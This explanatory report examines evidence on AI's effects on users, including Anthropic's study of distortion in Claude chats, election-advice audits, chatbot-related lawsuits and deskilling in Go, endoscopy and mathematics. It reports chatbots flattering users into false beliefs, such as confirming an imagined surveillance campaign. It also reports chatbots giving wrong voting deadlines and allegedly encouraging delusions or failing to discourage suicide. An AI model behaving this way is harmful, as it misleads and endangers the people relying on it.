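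Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of case, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

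In the reality distortion cases, the AI most often agreed with users too readily. It rarely invented things outright. Users typically asked for confirmation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. This pattern resembles the belief spirals in the mathematical models. In one group of conversations, Claude agreed that ordinary coincidences proved a surveillance campaign against the user.

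The action distortion cases are harder to judge. Some users kept asking for the exact wording of every romantic message and when to send it. But people have always asked friends what to write, and someone who struggles with words may express themselves better with a script. Sharma and colleagues had no comparable record of advice from friends.

### How users rated these chats

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed regret.

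Developers often use ratings like these to train a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like and guides the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with an AI's help and had Anthropic's preference model choose among as many as 32 replies to each. This hardly changed how often the selected reply took over the user's judgement, so the model did little to encourage or discourage that behaviour in the chatbot.

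The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects cannot explain all of this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but if the models alone had caused it, the rate should have jumped at once instead of rising gradually. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or fewer users may have been complaining about simple mistakes, so that troubling conversations made up more of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

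### From a rate to a count

Even a low rate can amount to many conversations when a system is widely used. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, its present 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 880 million conversations a day, assuming an average of five messages per conversation. At the Claude rate of 0.076%, roughly 670,000 of these would have severe potential for reality distortion, or about 335,000 if conversations averaged ten messages.

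This calculation gives only a rough idea of scale, because nobody has published the same measurement for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's users ask for technical help less often than Claude's do, which might raise the rate, and its models may flatter users more or less than Claude does. The result is also a count of conversations rather than people, and one troubled person could have dozens of conversations in a week.

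Above all, the classifier rated only the potential for harm, so its ratings do not support Futurism's report that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion". Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which can do harm but usually does not. A user may read the AI's confirmation of a plot and not believe it. Some of the groups of conversations that the researchers found also included role play, in which people said things they did not mean.

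Severe cases are so rare that even a low rate of classifier errors could distort the estimate of how common they are. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If it wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would equal 0.05% of all conversations, about two thirds of the rate it reported for reality distortion.

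Sharma and colleagues also searched the conversations for signs that harm had occurred, such as users expressing regret for sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. This is reasonable, but false alarms would inflate the figures. The researchers also could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation.

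### Public questions and clicks on sources

The best-known evidence that AI discourages people from sharing knowledge publicly comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity there with activity on similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was little help. Six months after ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

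If posts fall by 35% on a site whose users have ChatGPT and by 10% on similar sites whose users do not, 10 points of the larger fall probably have some other cause, and the comparison attributes the remaining 25 to ChatGPT. This method fails if something else, such as a rule change, affected only one of the sites. It still gives much better evidence than the fall on Stack Overflow alone.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the decline in posts affected experienced contributors as well as beginners, and that the remaining posts did not get noticeably better or worse votes. The questions people took to ChatGPT instead were therefore not only trivial ones. Programmers do not necessarily know less as a result, because many still got an answer, but those answers were no longer posted where others could find them.

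Website owners worry that AI summaries in search results will have a similar effect on them. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

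The gap is large, but the summary may not have caused all of it. Google shows summaries more often for full questions than for the name of a shop. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs only one line, while someone who searches for a shop probably wants its website. Clicks also measure only visits to a source, and many people who clicked in the past may have glanced at the page and left.

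### AI's traces in writing and speech

Researchers can estimate how much published text people write with AI, even though they cannot reliably identify individual AI-written documents. They measure how often many different words appear in text written before ChatGPT and in text known to be AI-generated, then find the mixture of the two that best matches recent writing. To illustrate with a single word, suppose it appears in 1 in every 1,000 human-written documents and 20 in every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it now appears in 5.75 in every 1,000, about a quarter of the documents would be AI-written.

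*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate that by late 2024 AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in American financial consumer complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. The method misses AI text that people have edited heavily. Its estimates will also become too low if it relies on words that were typical of older models, because newer models overuse different ones. Nor does it show whether AI supplied the ideas or only improved the grammar, though help with grammar could itself make someone better able to complain to a bank in a second language.

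*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. Speakers may have picked up the words from reading, or they may have been reading out scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Either way, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of homogenisation, because people can use the same words to disagree.

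### Voting advice before the 2026 midterms

Researchers without access to logs can put users' questions to a chatbot themselves and check the answers. The consultancy Dewey Square Group did this for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the American elections of November 2026. It tested Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and three Google products, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

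In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of all the answers on this topic had errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. When asked about a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

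Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through an interface meant for software developers. The non-profit replied that it had compared both ways of running the test in a separate internal study and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

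NPR posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but when the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry, every one except Google's Gemini listed candidates to match the voter's stated views. Such a list may well help a voter who knows what they want, but campaigns now write web pages specifically so that chatbots will repeat them, and a voter who asks for a quick list is unlikely to check its sources.

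Other tests have produced very different error rates. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers, who also used the developers' interface, rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). In May 2026, the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Each test used its own questions, chatbots and standards, so the lower figure in October is not evidence that chatbots improved.

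None of these rates shows whether voters would have done better without AI. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few people would spend hours researching their options in a county office. Velez said that a year earlier, he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots had since become more accurate.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that did include ordinary search, with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A falsehood that fact-checkers have already exposed is easier to catch than a deadline that differs from state to state, so a chatbot could do well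 on these questions but badly on questions about such deadlines.

Even an excellent test records only what chatbots answer. The October errors would have stopped people from voting only if voters had asked those questions, believed the answers and looked nowhere else, and nobody has counted how many did.

### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

The most serious reports are about people who became delusional, hurt others or died after long conversations with a chatbot. Each describes one person in detail over months, which a sample of separate conversations cannot do. But reporters and lawyers choose these cases because something terrible happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

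The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides rely on the same conversations, and both could be describing them accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one conversation and go along with a user's despair in another.

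In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states have yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on rules for all companies.

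Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy the same month. Families had sued it over the deaths of children who used the service, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of those cases. Neither the settlements nor the bankruptcy establishes that the chatbot caused a death, since companies settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial and go bankrupt for many reasons. The company says the service will continue under a new owner and that it will not hand over the accounts or data of users under 18.

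Chatbots have so many users that some tragedies would follow a conversation with one by coincidence. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. ChatGPT could also have prevented some deaths, and these would never appear in a lawsuit. This does not make any particular allegation less likely to be true. A chatbot's messages to someone may be strong evidence about that person's case, but they do not show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of deaths.

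### When a record can show cause

Logs, audits and case reports can show that something happens and sometimes how often. To show that AI caused it, researchers also need to know what would have happened without AI. A sudden loss of access can provide a comparison, as long as the loss is unrelated to how the users were doing.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe who still had access. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians had found ways around the block by then, so the recovery is not evidence that they had learned to manage without AI.

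Outages affect everyone at once and without warning, which makes it fairer in one way to compare people who had used the chatbot heavily with people who had rarely used it. But most outages end within hours, and many tasks can wait that long. A drop in work during an outage therefore shows that people were relying on the tool that day, but doesn't show that they had lost skill.

Age limits may be more useful for studying attachment. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over, since the two groups differ little except in access. But some teenagers lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, so this comparison would understate the effect of losing access.

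The nearest thing to a trial is a staged release in which the company chooses at random who gets a new model first. If Anthropic had given its new models to a random half of Claude's users in 2025, it could have checked whether troubling conversations became more common in that half than in the other. If paying customers or enthusiasts get the model first, the groups differ from the start. Companies can run such comparisons on millions of people at little cost, but they choose which results to publish.

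## Professions that AI has already changed

Chat logs rarely cover more than one conversation per person, and most trials of skill last minutes or weeks. Professions that adopted AI early provide longer records of people doing their real jobs. Go players, endoscopists, natural scientists and mathematicians have all kept formal control of their work. Players still choose their moves, doctors still hold the instrument, and researchers still decide what to publish. But AI has affected their skill, their judgement and the variety of their work in different ways.

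### Go players with a stronger teacher

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Within a few years, professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have made. For example, if a player's move left a 52% chance and the program's move would have left 55%, the player gave up 3 percentage points.

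Professionals made significantly better moves once superhuman programs existed. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and such moves became associated with better play. Tournament players may not consult a program during a game, so their improvement is one of the clearest signs that AI can make experts better at working without it.

Everyone got the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, although a record covering seven decades makes it harder to attribute the change to a slow trend. The program that rated the moves was also similar to those players study with, so a professional who had memorised an opening the programs rate highly would score well without understanding it, and might do badly once an opponent played something unexpected. A count of novel moves does not show whether games became more varied, because if a hundred players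 copied the same new opening, their games would become more alike.

### Doctors looking for growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctor has a high rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

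The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence of deskilling in any profession, a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (range 1.6 to 10.5).

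This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have changed. The season and the patients were different. If the centres tended to use AI for people at high risk, for instance, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but there may have been others they had not. The doctors also still used AI in some examinations. They may have got used to its help and searched less carefully without it, a lapse of attention that could disappear within weeks.

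Patients could still be better off overall. Suppose AI raises detection to 33% when doctors use it, while their unaided rate falls from 28% to 22%. The centre would then find adenomas in more patients than before as long as it used AI in at least about 55% of examinations. But if a software update made the AI miss one type of growth, doctors who were out of practice would be less likely to notice.

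A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a category that overlaps with adenomas.

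| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, but almost none of the gain remained in the last phase after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Before the adjustment, the doctors appeared to have kept some of the gain, but fewer of their patients in that phase had inflammatory bowel disease, and patients with this disease had fewer polyps. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so their individual results are weak evidence.

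AI did not detectably help the experienced doctors, which may be why their performance did not measurably fall when it was taken away. Their results are compatible with either a fall, to as low as about 23%, or a rise, to as high as about 31%. A decline as large as the one in the Polish study is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is quite possible. Both studies could be right, especially if the Polish doctors had come to rely on AI more.

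Doctors who train with AI may even do better later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have made the method look good. On present evidence, AI helps some endoscopists while they are using it, but it is unclear whether it weakens their skills afterwards.

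### Scientists who publish more, closer together

Researchers have measured scientists' output and the variety of their work, but not their unaided skill. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified AI use in 310,957 (0.75%) of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Most of that period came before chatbots, so the AI was mainly software that finds patterns in data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Those who went on to lead projects did so 1.37 years sooner.

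The groups may have differed from the start. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published at least one paper that used AI, which is more likely for scientists who publish more. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, about 2% of scientists with three papers would count as AI users, compared with 20% of those with thirty. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

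To measure variety, they used a language model to place papers on a map where papers on similar subjects are close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers. The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so scientists use it most where data are plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Many researchers seem to have worked on the same popular problem in parallel, which can duplicate effort but also produce useful replication.

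The result is weaker than the paper's title implies, because it compares AI papers with other papers. It does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. AI papers could cluster tightly in an area where nobody had worked before, which would make science broader.

Papers that used AI had fewer junior scientists on their teams, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 for other papers. Junior scientists mostly do technical work such as running experiments and analysing data, which is how they learn to lead projects. If AI does the analysis, a laboratory may need fewer of them, though the teams that use AI may always have been small. Junior scientists who used AI were also more likely than others to become project leaders, so AI could be reducing the number of training places while improving the prospects of the people who get one.

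### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed much faster. In a February 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared AI to an early-career graduate student. He quoted Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, who thought the subject was "quite 'safe'". In July, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported that another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at the work professional mathematicians do now. Its reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians that month, and many were still optimistic about AI's effect on their own research.

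On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on the faulty argument.

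AI lets mathematicians do more than they could without it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, used a model to do in a day routine work that would once have taken weeks, and felt like a conductor who no longer had to play every instrument. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems. Marketplace's *What it means when AI helps solve complex math problems* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University sees the new results as a gift. All three are established researchers who learned to do mathematics before AI could help much.

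People's control over the direction of research is less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions in OpenAI's collection were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer a journalist who asked. Mathematicians have always worked on questions that other people raised, but if AI both chooses the problems and solves them, they will have to decide afterwards which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts and thought only seven were relevant.

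### Trusting a proof that few people have read

Mathematicians have a safeguard that other professions lack. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. The checker would reject a proof that depended on a sign error. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results in its collection.

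Somebody still has to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind has some property, but the Lean file accidentally defines "network" as one with no connections. The proof may be valid but establish nothing of interest. A specialist can usually find such a mistake by reading the definitions and the theorem statement, which are much shorter than the proof. People can therefore still decide whether to accept a result as correct without following the proof itself.

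The other 58% of the results need human readers. If 5% of these were wrong, that would be about 11 of the 372 families, and nobody would know in advance which ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to have errors, perhaps serious ones. The quality of the writing varies too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of it AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers cited other people's work better than before.

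Mathematicians may learn nothing from a proof even if it is correct. Thomas Dietterich, who helps run arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before peer review, suggested treating the collection like a notebook left by a dead mathematician, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. People have begun to work through it. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof with an OpenAI model and several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Aaronson recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* that within a month Moshkovitz was explaining the proof to colleagues at a whiteboard.

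This is a good example of people using AI to recover their judgement after AI has done the work. It also took some of the best people in the field. If each of the 372 families needed four experts for three weeks, understanding them all would take one person about 90 years of work. Most results will need less effort than this one, but mathematicians will probably study the famous ones and leave many others unread.

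### A conference that asks for explanations

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its committee changed the rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee worried that it might receive too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them might be mediocre, and that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

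Authors may now submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and every submission is public. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and reviewers may use it too. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

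The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each. Despite the limit, the public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, slightly above the committee's forecast of 1,200 to 1,600. If each paper gets three reviews, the 99 committee members have to write or arrange about 50 each, compared with 24 before. The increase does not show how many papers AI wrote, since researchers may also have submitted more because they feared that others would soon solve the same problem.

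The video rule comes close to a test of effective control, because its purpose is to show whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. But an author can rehearse a talk that AI helped to write, and nobody asks questions during a recording. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos, which run 25 minutes each and would take nearly 700 hours in total. Short live interviews about a random sample of papers would be harder to fake. Hiring committees could also interview candidates about their papers, since the number of papers is now a much weaker sign of what a candidate can do.

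### What young mathematicians report

Established mathematicians have secure jobs and skills they learned without AI. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports how less established mathematicians felt about AI, based on a survey of 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. Almost all answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

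Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that 69.9% of respondents to the survey said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. It also reports that 76.3% thought AI would make permanent academic posts harder to get, 76.5% felt less motivated to do research, and 54.8% did not enjoy using AI for research.

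Brandenberger and colleagues spread the survey through departments and group chats, and call it an informal temperature check. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, but even if people whose chance had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would still be about 54%. The share also includes any fall in someone's chance of staying, not just decisions to leave, so someone who went from 60% to 55% would count the same as someone who had started applying for jobs in finance.

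The written answers give more information about skill, but they are personal impressions, and pupils and programmers in the trials often misjudged how AI affected them. One respondent sometimes asked AI to explain arguments in papers instead of working them out, and found that this made it harder to work out the next one alone. Others said AI helped them understand papers faster, find errors and get unstuck. But one of them had missed some obvious observations, because it was hard to look for a sixth idea after AI had suggested five. If many mathematicians get the same five suggestions, their work might begin to become more alike.

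Another respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper closely related to their own project. The writing was so dense that they could not make sense of the main theorem, and the project had been stuck for weeks. The human authors had formal control of the paper, since they chose to publish it, but none of them could give the clear explanation of the theorem that readers expect from an author.

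Some respondents had become afraid to share unfinished work in case somebody used AI to solve the problem first. One said it was no longer safe to list open problems at the end of a paper, which mathematicians traditionally do so that others can build on their work. Models of knowledge collapse predict that people will contribute less because AI makes learning less worthwhile, but these respondents hold back because AI makes it easier to take their ideas. If this becomes common, fewer open problems could be made public even as the number of theorems grows.

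Competition makes it hard for individuals to avoid using AI. One student avoided it to learn to solve problems, but saw that students who used it published more and feared they would look better to employers. Another would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up. This student would have followed a field-wide agreement to limit its use. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure among companies and governments in their argument about gradual disempowerment. Among respondents with paid subscriptions, 62% paid for them themselves, so the competition also favours people with money.

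Respondents proposed several remedies. One wanted supervisors to keep giving students small problems even when AI could solve them, because the respondent had got into research through a tedious calculation. The same respondent wanted journals to require a video lecture with each article. Others hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish as much as possible and that universities would value teaching and clear writing more. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises students to use AI to learn more mathematics and to keep up with the mathematics they discuss with it.

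### Why skill rose in one field and may have fallen in another

| Field | AI during the work itself | How people learn of a mistake | Reward for skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Not allowed in tournaments | They lose, or a program shows them afterwards | Prizes and rankings |
| Colonoscopy | On the screen | Often only if cancer appears later | Little |
| Natural science | Allowed | Somebody repeats or checks the work | Little |
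| Mathematics | Allowed | A reader or a proof checker finds it | Shrinking, though STOC's video rule rewards understanding |

Go players study with AI but compete without it, so their results depend on learning to do alone what the program shows them. Endoscopists have AI's help during examinations and no special reason to practise without it. This difference is consistent with the trials with pupils, who generally learned more when AI gave them hints or extra teaching than when it did their exercises.

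Feedback probably matters as well. A Go player can find out after a game which move lost the lead. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, and the patient may develop cancer years later and go to another hospital. Endoscopists could therefore lose skill without noticing, whereas a Go player who got worse would start losing games.

These explanations are plausible, but there are only a few cases, and neither the Go study nor the Polish one had a comparison group. The tasks also differ. Choosing a move in Go takes planning, and a player can learn general ideas from a program. Spotting a small growth depends more on constant attention, which people may lose and regain much more easily. The Norwegian result is another reason not to assume that using AI during the work always causes deskilling.

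A mathematics student can try a problem for a week and then compare their work with an AI's, as a Go player would, or ask the AI for the proof on the first day. Competition for jobs currently favours asking on the first day, because papers count towards a job even if the student skipped the week of struggle. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, worries that students will get publishable results without learning to solve problems. Mathematicians could then produce excellent work with AI for a generation while fewer people learned to judge the results.

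### Fields without a score or a proof checker

In law, teaching or government, no program can determine for certain which decision was best, or certify an argument as Lean certifies a proof. People in these fields also often neglect the checks they do have. Researchers have full control over their own papers and can find out in a minute whether a paper they cite exists. Yet Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

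Responsibility only works as a safeguard if somebody enforces it. Maruccia reports in TechSpot that arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is clear evidence that they posted AI-generated text without checking it. This discourages careless mistakes such as invented references, but not plausible arguments that are wrong. Finding such arguments still takes a reader who knows the subject. Researchers found inconsistencies in the data behind their own well-known study of AI and conspiracy beliefs, which *Science* has since marked with an expression of concern. They say the findings still hold in a new analysis.

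People in other professions can work alone before consulting AI, as Go players do. A civil servant could write down a recommendation before opening the AI's draft, and a teacher could mark a few essays before seeing the AI's marks. They would get regular practice, and could look more closely where their judgement differed greatly from the AI's. But while the Go player learns from the program which move was better, the civil servant learns only that the AI's draft differs. The civil servant therefore needs colleagues who are skilled enough without AI to help decide which is right.

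## Surveys of the public and of experts

Researchers survey the public about how AI has affected their skills, knowledge and friendships, and ask specialists what they expect to happen next. The answers are a fairly good guide to how many people use AI and what they want from it. They are a poor guide to whether AI has changed what people can do, because most people have no record of this, as a Go player has of games won and lost. The figures for the public also come from American surveys, and people elsewhere may answer differently.

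### How Americans think chatbots affect them

In February 2026, 49% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) said they used chatbots. Pew asked these 2,605 users whether chatbots helped or hurt them in each of five ways.

| | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive they are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed they are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
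| How creative they are | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| How happy they are | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Their relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Some of these answers fit what researchers have measured. Most users noticed no effect on their happiness, and the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI detected no improvement in well-being. Users who feel better informed may well be right, since people in one trial learned as much about politics from talking to AI as from searching the internet. But these users might have learned just as much by searching the internet.

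The answers on productivity are harder to trust. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Turkish pupils who learned less with a plain chatbot didn't notice. Pew's question is also about how productive people are with a chatbot's help, so someone who could no longer write a report alone might truthfully answer that chatbots help their productivity a lot.

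Pew asked only current users these questions, which probably makes the results look better. Suppose chatbots harm the work of 10 users in every 100, and half of those 10 stop using them. A survey of the remaining 95 would find that only about 5% were harmed.

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effects on others than about its effects on themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 53% of adults said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said it would improve it. Half expected it to hurt people's ability to form meaningful relationships, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). Yet only 11% of all adults thought chatbots hurt their own creativity, while 21% thought they helped it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity*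 (2026).

The first question is about everyone in the future, and the second is about oneself now. People may also think that others use AI less sensibly than they do. But both answers could be correct. In the story-writing experiment, AI ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike as a group, which no single writer could have seen. Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 were as likely to think that chatbots hurt their creativity as that they helped it, according to Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026).

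In a January 2026 survey of 1,005 registered voters, 53% said AI had not made much difference in their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

### Trust in what chatbots say

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults in July and August where they got information about the government. About 22% got it from a chatbot at least once a week, up from 12% in 2024. The share who trusted government information from chatbots a great deal or quite a bit rose from 3% to 7% over the same period, but 71% trusted it only a little or not at all. By comparison, 12% trusted such information from social media a great deal or quite a bit, and 20% trusted it that much from national newspapers.

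Low trust does not necessarily protect people. In the persuasion trials, chatbots changed people's views even when they knew the AI would try to persuade them. AP-NORC also found that 37% of adults thought it was easy to know whether information was true, almost the same share as in 2024. But in the contest between AI and human persuaders, people barely noticed when more of a persuader's claims were false.

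### How many voters asked a chatbot

Estimates of how many Americans used AI to prepare for the November 2026 elections vary widely.

| Survey | When | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, 1,892 people weighted to match registered voters | May | Plan to ask chatbots about politics | 15% |
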